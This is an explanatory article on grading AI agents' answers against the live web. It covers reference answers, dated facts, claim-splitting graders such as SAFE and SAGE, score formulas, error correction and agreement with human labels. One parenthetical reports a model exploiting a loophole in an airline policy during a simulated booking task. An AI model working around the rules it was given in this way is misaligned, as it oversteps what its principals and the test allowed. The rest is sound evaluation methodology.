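# Grading AI Agents' Answers Against the Live Web

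## What it means to grade against the live web

Grading against the live web means checking an AI system's answers against evidence found online at the time of grading, rather than against a prewritten answer key. The grader is usually another AI system with a search tool. The method suits systems that do research by reading web pages, writing reports, and answering questions about prices, office-holders or recent events, because answer keys for this work often do not exist or are out of date.

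### Agents, graders and reference answers

The *agent* is the AI system under test. It consists of a language model (a program trained to produce text) and the software that lets the model take many steps in a row, such as running a search, opening a page and searching again. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, points out that a test of an agent measures the two together, so the same model may score worse with a poor search tool than with a good one.

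The *grader* decides whether the agent's output is correct. It can be code, a language model or a person, and Anthropic compares the three. Code is fast and returns the same verdict every time, but it rejects valid answers that come in an unexpected form. A language model can handle free text, but it costs more than code and may return different verdicts on the same output. Human experts are slow and expensive, but they set the standard against which developers calibrate language-model graders. A *web-searching grader* looks for evidence on the live web before it gives a verdict.

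In the simplest tests, the grader doesn't need to find evidence, because the benchmark (a published set of tasks used to compare systems) includes a *reference answer* for every question. In an example OpenAI provides for developers, an agent searches the web to answer questions such as who was the first man to walk on the moon. The grader, OpenAI's model o3, receives the query, the agent's text and the stored answer "neil armstrong", and returns "pass" or "fail". The answer to that question will not change, but the set also gives "google" as the reference answer for the most popular search engine, which could become outdated.

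### Where a stored answer runs out

Fixed answers became the norm because they make grading easier. A single short answer can be graded automatically, without the expense and subjectivity of marking long texts, as *DeepSearchQA* (2026) explains. But question writers have to pick questions that suit the format. The writers for *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a test of web browsing in Korean contexts, had to make sure that each question has exactly one answer and that the answer stays the same over time. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) calls this a common compromise and objects that it moves tests away from what people really search for. Its example is a request for several pieces of furniture, within a budget, from IKEA's website. Many different combinations would satisfy the request, and a shop's catalog changes constantly.

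Length is a separate problem because a research agent may return a report of a thousand words or more, and nobody can list in advance the statements it will contain. Graders therefore split the report into *claims*, which are single checkable statements, and check them one at a time. According to *DeepFact* (2026), one report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

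Even fairly short answers to open questions are hard to grade. Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, argue that models phrase and frame their answers in too many ways for anyone to practically list every acceptable one. Experts may also disagree about more than phrasing, such as whether a report covers its subject properly, and Anthropic notes that a market scan and a scientific report require different standards. A web search can't settle that kind of disagreement the way it can settle who runs a company.

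A *time-sensitive question* is one whose correct answer changes over time. *SituatedQA* (Zhang and Choi, 2021) formally defines *a*ᵢ as the answer to a question *q* when someone asks it in the context *c*ᵢ, which for time-sensitive questions is a date. For example, the answer to "Who made the most three point shots in the NBA?" was Reggie Miller in 2005 and Ray Allen in 2014. A reference answer to such a question is therefore incomplete without a date.

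How soon the answer key goes out of date depends on the question. Piryani, Mert and Jatowt (2026), in *How often do Answers Change?*, sort questions into twelve classes by the expected time until the answer first changes, from "within an hour" to "not expected to change". The chemical symbol for gold is not expected to change, while the name of the US president typically changes every few years. They also separate questions whose answers change at a steady pace from those whose pace depends on circumstances. The leader of the Olympic medal table may change often during the Games and not at all between them, so no single refresh interval suits that answer. If maintainers never refresh it, they penalize the agents with the most current information. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) describes how a grader marks a correct response as wrong because the stored answer is outdated.

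### Three ways to decide whether an answer is correct

A grader that compares answers with a stored reference answer applies the same standard to every agent, in every run, on any day. It only has to judge whether two short texts agree. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) instructs the grader not to solve the problem itself or defend any answer that differs from the stored one. If the fact changes and nobody updates the stored answer, a grader following such instructions cannot correct for it.

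Checking against a *fixed corpus* holds the evidence constant instead. A fixed corpus is a stored set of documents, the same for every agent and every run. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, supplied a much simpler target than truth for this kind of grading. For an answer *y* and a knowledge source *C*, the score is

score(*y*, *C*) = (number of claims in *y* that *C* supports) ÷ (number of claims in *y*).

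In their own tests, *y* was a biography and *C* was Wikipedia. The definition deliberately replaces "true" with "supported by *C*", because sources conflict and readers trust different ones. The agent therefore loses credit for a true claim that *C* omits and gains credit for a false claim that *C* contains. But anyone can repeat the grading years later on the same evidence if *C* is a *snapshot*, a dated, saved copy. Wikipedia keeps changing, so Zhang and Choi, for instance, used the copy from February 20, 2021. Even with a snapshot, two graders may find different passages in *C* or read the same passage differently.

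Min and colleagues also assume that the pieces of information in *C* do not conflict with each other, which they consider reasonable for biographies and Wikipedia. This assumption often fails on the open web.

A grader that searches the live web in effect uses whatever the search engine returns that day as its *C*. The grader of Badshah and colleagues writes a query, reads up to three results, notes what is still missing and searches again, for three rounds in all, before it gives a verdict. SAFE, an earlier method for long answers, sends a Google query for every claim. The tester can fix the grading model, its instructions, the search tool and the number of rounds, but the facts, the pages and the ranking of the results can still change, as can the wording of the queries, because the grader writes them as it goes. In return, the tester can get verdicts on questions without an answer key,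 including questions about events after the grading model's training. A model that grades from memory alone can't look up those events, and Badshah and colleagues list confidently approving outdated answers among its typical failures.

Some graders only open the pages that the agent cites. *Mind2Web 2* includes a check of this sort. As *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out, this tests whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true. An agent that copies an error from a cited page passes, and claims without a citation are not checked. *DeepResearchEval* therefore has its grader search the web for each statement.

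### Three roles of the web in a test

An evaluation can be called "live" because the agent gets information from the live web, the grader checks answers against it, or the agent acts on live websites. A test may combine any of these.

When the web is the agent's source, it supplies the material for the answer but doesn't determine how the grader reaches a verdict. OpenAI's worked example and BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-find facts with short answers, both combine a live source with a stored key. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stored key but gives agents a fixed corpus for BrowseComp questions. When the web is the grader's evidence, the grader searches it to check the answer, as described above. The agent doesn't have to search too. The models that Badshah and colleagues tested answered without a search tool, and only the grader went online.

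In the remaining role, the agent does something on a website, such as setting a filter, dragging a map or placing an order. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built the tasks in *CAP* on 108 real websites. One task is to choose a laptop by comparing offers and stock across several shops, reading the negative reviews and watching video reviews. They started with 139 candidate sites and dropped those that block automated visitors or require a login, so even a live test covers only the sites that agents can access.

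Grading an action differs from grading a statement. In Anthropic's example, an agent reports that it has booked a flight, and the grader must check whether the reservation exists in the database. A tester can check the database of a replica site, but usually not an airline's. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) adds that real sites change constantly, which makes it difficult to verify automatically whether an agent has completed its task. In *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) note that simulated sites behave the same way every time but don't change as the real web does, while real sites change in ways that experimenters can't control. Their solution is three replica sites, each in six designs modeled on different eras of the web.

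| Test | Agent's source | What the grader checks against | Site on which the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's worked example | Live web | Stored answer | None |
| Chen and colleagues | Fixed corpus | Stored answer | None |
| Min and colleagues | Model's memory, or a search engine | Wikipedia | None |
| Badshah and colleagues | Model's memory | Live web search | None |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Live web | Task-specific criteria and the cited pages | Live sites, where the task needs them |
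| Ishmam and Marino | Replica sites | Coded checks of the result | Replica sites |

### The as-of date, the answer date and the grading date

Every verdict on a time-sensitive question involves at least three dates. The *as-of date* is the date for which the answer must be true. The *answer date* is when the agent answers. The *grading date* is when the grader looks for evidence. For a fact that doesn't change, such as the chemical symbol for gold, these dates could be decades apart without affecting the verdict.

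Suppose a tester asks an agent on March 3 who the chief executive of Norrland Pumps, an invented company, is. The agent searches the web and correctly names Ingrid Vale. On March 9 Vale leaves and Tomas Reke takes over. On March 13 a web-searching grader finds Reke's name on the company's site and in the news, and marks the agent's answer as wrong. The agent made no mistake, and the grader read its sources accurately. The tester never stated an as-of date, so the grader in effect judged the answer as of March 13.

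This is a *false fail*: a correct answer that the grader marks as wrong. The opposite error is a *false pass*, a wrong answer that the grader marks as correct, and the same company can supply one. Suppose the tester does want the chief executive as of March 3, but the agent only runs on March 12 and names Reke. A grader that searches on March 13 without the as-of date will confirm the name. (False fails can also happen with no change on the web at all. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy during a simulated booking task and got the user a better result, which the test as written counted as a failure.)

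Real test questions have the same weakness. Badshah and colleagues use the question "Where is EMNLP this year?", which refers to a conference on language processing. The right answer was Suzhou, China, when they ran their experiments in 2025, but the 2026 conference is in Hungary.

The obvious fix is to write the date into the question. Zhang and Choi do this by adding a phrase such as "as of 2017", and the real-time test with the strict grader gives its agents the current time as their reference point. The grader also needs the date and evidence about that date, which gets harder to find once news about Reke has pushed Vale down the search results. More specific labels would at least help the tester see what went wrong. *GT-FENG* (2026) labels a wrong answer by whether it matches a documented answer for another place or time. Judged as of March 13, "Vale" would count as right for another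 time, while the name of someone who never ran the company would match no documented answer.

A document's dates are easy to confuse. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (2026) distinguishes between the date a question is about, the date a page was revised, and the date someone collected it. If a grader on March 13 fetches a copy of Norrland's site archived on March 1, the copy still shows Vale's name, and the later fetch does not make it evidence about March 13.

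### How the evidence moves

In the Norrland case the fact itself changed, but the evidence can also change while the fact stays the same. *Link rot* means that a page can no longer be reached at its address. For example, the link to the press release that announced Vale's appointment now returns an error. *Content drift* means that the address still works but the content has changed. Columbia Journalism Review gives the example of whitehouse.gov, whose content and structure change with each new administration. Content drift is harder to detect because the page loads normally and, as *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* notes, the changes often come unannounced.

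*Search drift* means that the same query returns different pages at different times. A grader may get different results on Thursday than on Monday even if no page has been changed or removed. Unless the tester saved the results, nobody can reconstruct what the grader received.

*Temporal leakage* occurs when information from after the as-of date reaches an agent or grader that should not have it, such as an article about Reke's appointment in a test about March 3. *Search-time contamination* occurs when a search during the test returns material derived from the test, such as a web page that reprints the benchmark's questions and answers.

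## How a web-searching grader works and how its errors change a score

The usual way to grade a long answer against the web comes from SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024. SAFE splits an answer into claims, an idea taken from FActScore, but checks them against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. Later graders change individual steps, but it is easiest to see in SAFE how the steps fit together and where each can go wrong.

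### From an answer to a list of labels

Suppose an agent's report on Norrland Pumps, the invented company from the previous section, says: "Ingrid Vale has been chief executive since 2021. She has doubled the firm's exports." SAFE uses a language model to split this into claims, such as "Ingrid Vale is chief executive", "Vale has held the post since 2021" and "She has doubled the firm's exports".

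The split can already distort the answer. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, ran SAFE's splitting step on answers from Microsoft's Copilot. Of the resulting claims, 96.6% followed from what the assistant had written, so roughly one in thirty blamed it for something it had not said. The claims covered 87.4% of the checkable details. The grader never looks at the remaining details, and an error among them costs the agent nothing. (A language model did this counting, though the two researchers checked samples of its work by hand and mostly agreed.)

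SAFE also extracts statements that don't need checking. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) lists "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV" among SAFE's claims. In another case, SAFE made four overlapping claims about Longwood House, from "Longwood House is a place" to the claim that it is one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world, so one description counts four times in the score. Splitting too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that compound statements left whole tended to be accepted when the evidence supported only part of them. Splitting some statements also loses part of their meaning. If a report says that a 1968 championship solidified Chuck Norris's reputation as a martial artist, a grader can confirm both the win and the reputation without learning whether the win solidified the reputation.

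Next, a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. "She has doubled the firm's exports" becomes "Ingrid Vale has doubled the exports of Norrland Pumps". The rewritten claim may omit context that affects the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith argues for government regulation. A grader given only "John Smith supports government regulations" may find evidence that he opposes regulation in another field and fail the claim. To see how often this happens, they wrote a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searched separately for each version, and compared the verdicts. With Google Search, the verdicts differed for 12.5% of SAFE's claims. For another 9.2%, both versions passed, but the evidence found for the shorter one did not support the fuller one, so the grader reached the right verdict from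 inadequate evidence.

SAFE then drops claims it classifies as irrelevant to the question. Song and colleagues found that this check also removes claims worth verifying. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, saw no completely irrelevant statements in the answers they examined and left the check out of their own grader. A dropped claim counts neither for nor against the agent, so the check can hide an error or discard a correct detail.

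For each claim that remains, a model writes a Google query and refines it after seeing the results. The default is five queries per claim, and in Metropolitansky and Larson's reconstruction the grader keeps the top three results for each query. That could give it fifteen different pages, but Zhao and colleagues observed many duplicates. They also suspect that extra results distract the grader. When nothing runs in parallel, grading an answer takes about 28 minutes and costs $0.49, and the search can still miss the page needed to settle a claim.

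The grader mostly reads snippets, the few lines that a search engine shows under each link. Snippets work well when a page states the claim in similar words, but badly when the grader has to connect facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. No snippet mentioned stuffed tigers and the Meiji era together, so the claim failed even though nothing contradicted it.

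In the last step, the grader labels the claim. SAFE can label it supported, irrelevant or unsupported (*Confirmation bias*, 2025). "Unsupported" covers both claims that the search results contradict and claims that they neither support nor contradict. Song and colleagues had people compare 320 claims with the search results for them. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 2.8%, and neither supported nor contradicted the rest. Their own grader also treats the last two groups alike. A true claim can therefore fail because the search found nothing about it, which is most likely for obscure or very new facts.

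A grader may also have the right evidence and still give the wrong label. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a system checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. The system retrieved a sentence saying that the holiday honors those contributions. The model correctly wrote in its reasoning that the claim was false, but then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, an automatic check changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong.

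The system made this kind of error repeatedly. In a setup where the evidence was easy to find, it gave "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a definite answer, and the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide in 15 of those cases, and the automatic checks overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. When the same system had to search the full collections, including some twenty million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Whether search or judgment is the weaker part seems to depend a good deal on how hard the evidence is to find.

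### Turning labels into a score: F1@K

The share of supported claims alone makes a poor score for long answers, because an agent could get full marks with a single safe sentence. SAFE's score, *F1@K*, therefore also rewards giving enough information. Let *n* be the number of claims that the grader checked, *S* the number it labeled as supported, and *K* the number of supported claims that counts as enough. Then

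precision *P* = *S* ÷ *n*

recall *R* = the smaller of *S* ÷ *K* and 1

F1@K = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*), or 0 if *S* = 0.

If *K* = 20, a short answer with 12 claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.6, and a score of 0.75. A long answer with 30 claims, 21 of them supported, has a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1, and a score of about 0.82. The long answer scores higher despite its nine unsupported claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the score favors longer answers and say it is debatable whether these should always be preferred.

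With *K* = 12 the short answer would get a perfect 1 and the long one would stay at 0.82, so the choice of *K* can decide which answer scores higher. Song and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they tested, which gave 32 for one set of prompts and 11 for another. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this kind of score with GPT-5 as the grader, takes the median number of supported claims instead. Under either rule, adding a few systems that give long answers to the comparison can raise *K* and lower the score of a system whose answers haven't changed.

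*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) replaces *S* with *n* in the recall formula, so unsupported claims also count toward recall. With *K* = 20, an answer with 20 claims, half of them supported, scores 0.5 under the original formula and 0.67 under this one, so "F1@K" may refer to different quantities in different papers.

The formula also determines how much a grading error lowers the score. As long as *S* is no larger than *K*, it simplifies to 2*S* ÷ (*n* + *K*). If the grader wrongly fails two of the twelve claims in the short answer, the score drops by one sixth, from 24/32 = 0.75 to 20/32 = 0.625. Precision alone would also drop by one sixth, but from 1 instead of 0.75, because it doesn't penalize the answer for being short.

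### Searching in rounds

Badshah and colleagues built SAGE to grade short answers. It gives one verdict on the whole answer rather than splitting it into claims. Its search is more elaborate, running in a loop with a memory.

The grader takes a question *x* and the agent's answer *y*, and keeps a memory *M*, which starts empty. In each round, a model writes a search query from *x* and *M*. The first query is therefore based only on the question and doesn't assume that the answer is correct. The model summarizes the search results, then compares the summary with *y* and notes whether the evidence supports the answer, contradicts it or is inconclusive, and what is still missing. It adds the query, summary and note to *M*. After three rounds, the model reads *x*, *y* and all of *M*, and returns 1 or 0 with a written reason. Each verdict takes ten model calls and three searches.

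The loop lets the grader recover from a bad first query, but an early mistake can also spread because every later step reads the same memory. Badshah and colleagues examined 100 cases in which SAGE disagreed with the majority of human graders. The model reasoned badly from accurate evidence in 32 cases, misunderstood the question and searched on that basis in 23, and had incomplete evidence in 15. In another 13, the evidence was inconclusive and the model fell back on what it had learned in training, and in 7 it handled conflicting sources badly. (The published categories add up to 90.) The researchers also point out that SAGE has no means of discounting several sources that agree on something outdated, and that more searching can't fix this.

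Outside SAGE, the evidence for repeated searching is mixed. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested a grader that could request a second round of search when it was unsure. Accuracy rose from 38.1% to 47.6% on 63 real-world claims from AVeriTeC, a difference of six claims, but fell from 60.0% to 56.4% on 55 claims from ClimateCheck, a difference of two. Giving the same model the correct evidence made a larger difference, raising accuracy to 87.3% on AVeriTeC and 70.9% on ClimateCheck. Pavlíček and colleagues compared a single search with several adaptive methods that used two to nine times as many model calls, and found no consistent gain. Badshah and colleagues themselves saw results get worse in a fourth round, as redundant pages accumulated.

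None of SAGE's steps takes a date as an input, so "Where is EMNLP this year?" gets whatever answer is right on the day of the search.

### Truth as a function of question and date

The missing input is the date. Let *T*(*q*, *a*, *t*) be 1 if *a* is a correct answer to question *q* on date *t*, and 0 otherwise. If *q* asks who Norrland's chief executive is, then *T*(*q*, "Vale", March 3) = 1 and *T*(*q*, "Vale", March 13) = 0.

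Without the as-of date, a grader can at best report *T* for the grading date. Even flawless searching and reading then give the tester a wrong verdict whenever *T* differs between the two dates:

| Answer correct on the as-of date? | Answer correct on the grading date? | Verdict from current evidence | Result for the tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Pass | Right |
| Yes | No | Fail | False fail |
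| No | Yes | Pass | False pass |
| No | No | Fail | Right |

Web pages often lag behind the facts, so the date their information describes can also affect the grade. Suppose the tester asks about March 10, the day after Tomas Reke took over, and grades the answer that same day. The agent has found the announcement and names Reke, but the grader's search returns only older pages that still name Vale. Although the as-of date and the grading date match, the grader marks the answer wrong because its evidence describes an earlier date, which penalizes the agent for having newer information.

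The share of questions exposed to this varies from test to test. Zhang and Choi estimated that about 16.5% of the questions in NQ-Open, a widely used set of search-engine questions, have answers that depend on when or where someone asks. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report that 46% of their 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media have answers that can change over time. The effect on a score depends on how many answers actually change between the as-of date and the grading date, which neither figure measures.

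Niwa and colleagues supply the missing date by labeling each claim for a stated reference time and giving that time to the grader. Zhuang (2025), in *PASS-FC*, works out a period for every claim. The grader uses the claim's own date if there is one, counts back from a fixed validation date for a phrase like "three years ago", and uses the validation date itself if the claim gives no time. Zhuang's example is the claim that Universal Studios features a Madagascar zone, which was once true but had become false by the validation date, December 21, 2024. Old pages about the zone would mislead a grader that had no date. Zhuang's grader passes a claim only if the evidence covers the claim's whole period. That should prevent many false passes but probably cause some false fails, since few pages specify how long their contents remain true.

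### What grader errors do to a score

Two rates from medical testing are enough to describe how often a grader is wrong. *Sensitivity*, Se, is the share of correct answers that it passes. *Specificity*, Sp, is the share of wrong answers that it fails. "Correct" means correct on the as-of date, so outdated evidence lowers these rates just as misreading does. If 5% of correct answers go out of date before grading, an otherwise perfect grader has an Se of 0.95.

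Let *p* be the true share of correct answers. The grader passes a share Se of these. Of the wrong answers, which make up 1 − *p*, it passes a share 1 − Sp. The score that the tester sees is the sum:

observed score = *p* · Se + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp).

A grader with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.70 passes 95% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions. System A gets 900 right, and the grader passes 855 of those plus 30 of the 100 wrong ones, for a score of 0.885, which is below its true accuracy of 0.90. System B gets 800 right, and the grader passes 760 of those plus 60 of the 200 wrong ones, for a score of 0.82, which is above its true accuracy of 0.80.

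Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the bias changes direction at *p* = (1 − Sp) ÷ (2 − Se − Sp), which is about 0.857 for this grader. The grader overstates the scores of systems below that level and understates the scores of those above it. It also multiplies the gap between any two systems by Se + Sp − 1, here 0.65, so a true lead of 10 points appears as 6.5. The two systems stay in the same order if the grader makes errors at the same rates for both.

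That condition can easily fail. Suppose A's advantage comes from newer facts, some of which are missing from the pages that the grader finds. The grader then fails more of A's correct answers, and its Se for A drops to 0.85, while nothing changes for B. A's observed score becomes 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.795, below B's 0.82, even though A is the better system. A smaller drop could also reverse the ranking, since the two systems tie when Se for A is about 0.878, which corresponds to 65 additional false fails among A's 900 correct answers.

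This kind of reversal has happened with real graders, though not because of outdated pages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared the models Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 points, but the raw verdicts of the grader, Mistral Large, put it behind by 12.7 points, with a 95% confidence interval that ruled out a lead. The grader was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when they came from Gemma. Se + Sp − 1 was about 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and a value of 0 would mean that the verdicts carried no information.

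Many combinations of Se and Sp can produce the same overall rate of agreement with people, so that rate alone is not enough to work out how a grader's errors change a score. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, found that SAFE matched the human majority on about 84% of claims, but SAFE's Se and Sp can't be calculated from that figure. If 90% of the answers are correct, a grader with Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.70 gives the right verdict 92.5% of the time and produces a score of 0.885. A grader with Se = 1 and Sp = 0.25 is right just as often but produces a score of 0.975.

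### Correcting the score, and when that fails

If the tester knows both rates, solving the formula for *p* recovers the true share:

*p* = (observed score + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

This gives (0.885 − 0.30) ÷ 0.65 = 0.90 for A's original score and 0.80 for B's. The correction goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on screening tests. Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model graders, with Se and Sp estimated from answers that both people and the grader have labeled.

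The formula requires Se + Sp to be greater than 1. If the sum is exactly 1, the grader passes correct and wrong answers equally often, so its score does not depend on *p*, and the denominator is zero. If the sum is just above 1, the denominator is tiny, so small errors in the estimated rates cause large errors in the result.

Even with a reasonable grader, the number of human labels limits how precise the score can be. If Se = 0.95 and Sp = 0.70 are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong answers, Lee and colleagues' variance formula gives a 95% interval of about ±0.06 around a true share of correct answers of 0.90, even on a very large test.

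The correction can also produce an impossible negative value, which happens whenever the observed share is below 1 − Sp. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which uses the formula to count similar pairs of review comments, sets such results to zero. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a batch of conversations in which the grader flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23. The observed share of defects in that batch is zero, and the formula can't return anything above zero from it, so the correction can't recover a kind of error that the grader never detects.

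The most serious mistake when comparing two systems is to correct both scores with the same pair of rates. In the example with newer facts, a tester who assumes Se = 0.95 for A as well would "correct" A's score from 0.795 to about 0.76 and B's to 0.80, so B's false lead would grow from 2.5 points to almost 4. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correction with shared rates likewise increased Gemma's apparent deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Estimating the rates separately for each model removed the confident error but left an interval from −0.635 to +0.528, which is too wide to be useful. A different estimator, which relies more on the human labels when the grader is poor, got the direction right but put Gemma's lead at 14.9 points, about three times its true size.

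Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labeled answers differ from the test answers, as long as the grader's verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. That may be close enough to true for many graders, but it is unlikely for a web-searching grader, whose verdict also depends on how old the fact is and how many pages mention it. Se is likely to be lower for facts from last week than for facts from last year, so a system that supplies more of the recent facts would have a lower Se overall. The rates may also change with the search results, so rates estimated from human labels collected in March might not hold in September. At a minimum, a tester would need labels for each system, collected close to the grading date and covering enough recent facts.

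Correcting a score for grader errors adjusts the total, not the individual verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader made 24 errors on the labeled items, 8 in one direction and 16 in the other. These partly canceled, so the overall rate was off by only 4 points. That is accurate enough for estimating a rate, but it doesn't show which verdicts to trust.

### How errors add up in long answers

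A grader with a low error rate per claim may still make errors in many of the answers it grades. Suppose it wrongly fails 3% of correct claims, and its errors are independent. The probability that it passes all 20 claims in a fully correct answer is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, so it wrongly fails at least one claim in about 46% of such answers.

The table gives the chance that a fully correct answer has at least one flagged claim. Eleven claims is close to the average in Niwa and colleagues' data, and 23 is the average that Rajendhran and colleagues report for answers of about 14 sentences.

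| Claims in the answer | 1% false fails per claim | 3% false fails per claim |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 10% | 28% |
| 20 | 18% | 46% |
| 23 | 21% | 50% |
| 100 | 63% | 95% |

To flag no more than 5% of fully correct 20-claim answers, the grader would have to reduce the share of correct claims it wrongly fails to about 0.26%.

The effect of these errors depends on the scoring rule. If the score is the share of supported claims, the correct 20-claim answer gets 0.97 on average instead of 1, a drop few people would notice. If one unsupported claim is enough to fail the answer, nearly half of such fully correct answers fail. A strict rule also makes failures harder to interpret. Suppose one of the 20 claims is wrong, and the grader catches wrong claims 70% of the time. It then fails the answer about 83% of the time, but in about 13% of all gradings it does so only because it flagged correct claims,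 having missed the wrong one.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the grader's errors are independent. Zhao and colleagues found only a weak correlation, of about 0.1, between factual errors in neighboring claims, and almost none at greater distances, but they measured the writing model's errors. A grader's errors have other causes, and a single outdated page may affect every claim that depends on it. If the errors always came together, the grader would flag 3% of the correct 20-claim answers and fail all 20 claims in each, which would still average 0.6 false fails per answer. Real graders probably fall somewhere between these two cases, and their errors are most likely to cluster on time-sensitive subjects. Most of the claims in a report on Reke's first week at Norrland Pumps could fail at once, while those in a report on the company's founding all pass.

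## Studies that compare web-searching graders with human labels

To estimate the sensitivity and specificity of web-searching graders, studies use labels from crowd workers, graduate researchers, PhD-level specialists, and sometimes another language model that compares answers with a stored key. The agreement a study reports depends heavily on who did the labeling and what evidence they used.

### SAFE and the crowd workers

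The oldest of these comparisons is in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, where Wei and colleagues ran SAFE on about 16,000 claims that crowd workers had already labeled. SAFE gave the same label as the workers 72% of the time. The researchers then took a random 100 of the claims on which SAFE and the workers disagreed and checked each one themselves, with access to the whole web. They sided with SAFE on 76 of them.

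The paper concludes that language models can outperform crowd workers at this task. That may be right, but the comparison was not quite even, because the workers had labeled the claims for FActScore using Wikipedia, while SAFE could use anything Google returned. If a newspaper confirms a detail that Wikipedia omits, the two labels differ even though neither labeler made a mistake. The sample is also small. SAFE won 76 of the 100 disagreements sampled, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 83%. The people who judged those disagreements had also built SAFE.

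The larger gap is in the claims on which SAFE and the workers agreed, which the researchers did not recheck in this way. If all of those labels were right, SAFE's accuracy would be 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.76, or about 93%. Every error that SAFE shared with the workers lowers that figure, and shared errors are easy to imagine, since a person and a program can both trust the same mistaken page. Reviewing only the disagreements can raise a grader's apparent accuracy above its agreement rate, but it can never reveal these errors. (OpenAI reports a similar agreement rate, 75%, for a web-searching grader that it compared with people.)

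### SAGE and the graduate researchers

Badshah and colleagues tested SAGE on short answers from three models, using 300 questions from each of five datasets. They had human labels for only two: AmbigQA, whose questions can have more than one reading, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Three graduate researchers saw each question, the stored reference answer and the model's answer, but not the model's name. Each marked the answer as true or false, and the majority vote determined the final label.

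The results are in *Cohen's kappa*, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The same κ can correspond to quite different rates of raw agreement. If half of the answers are correct and the grader passes half, κ = 0.70 means the grader and the human labels agree on 85% of all answers. If 90% are correct and the grader passes 90%, chance alone gives 82% agreement, and κ = 0.70 means almost 95% agreement.

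The table shows how well two grading models agreed with the human majority (κ), first from memory and then with SAGE. The last column gives κ for GPT-4 with the stored answer and no search tool.

| Dataset | Model that answered | GPT-4o-mini, memory | GPT-4o-mini, SAGE | Gemini 1.5 Pro, memory | Gemini 1.5 Pro, SAGE | GPT-4 with stored answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
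| AmbigQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| AmbigQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o-mini | 0.38 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| HotpotQA | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Search helped in every row. Without it, the graders tended to accept whatever answer they received. When GPT-4o-mini graded its own AmbigQA answers, a single search with no summary or follow-up raised κ from 0.38 to 0.65. Summarizing the evidence and checking whether it was sufficient raised κ to 0.74, and the full three rounds raised it to 0.91. Gemini also reached 0.91 on the same answers, which suggests that the high agreement was not a result of GPT-4o-mini grading itself.

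On HotpotQA, however, the grader with the stored answer did better than either searching grader in every row. On questions that combine several facts, searching only partly makes up for not using a good answer key.

The labels also limit what a high κ can show here. The researchers marked an answer as true if it matched the reference answer, so κ measures how well a grader can search the web to reproduce labels that people assigned using the reference answers. If a reference answer is out of date, a grader that finds the current answer and marks it true counts as disagreeing with the humans.

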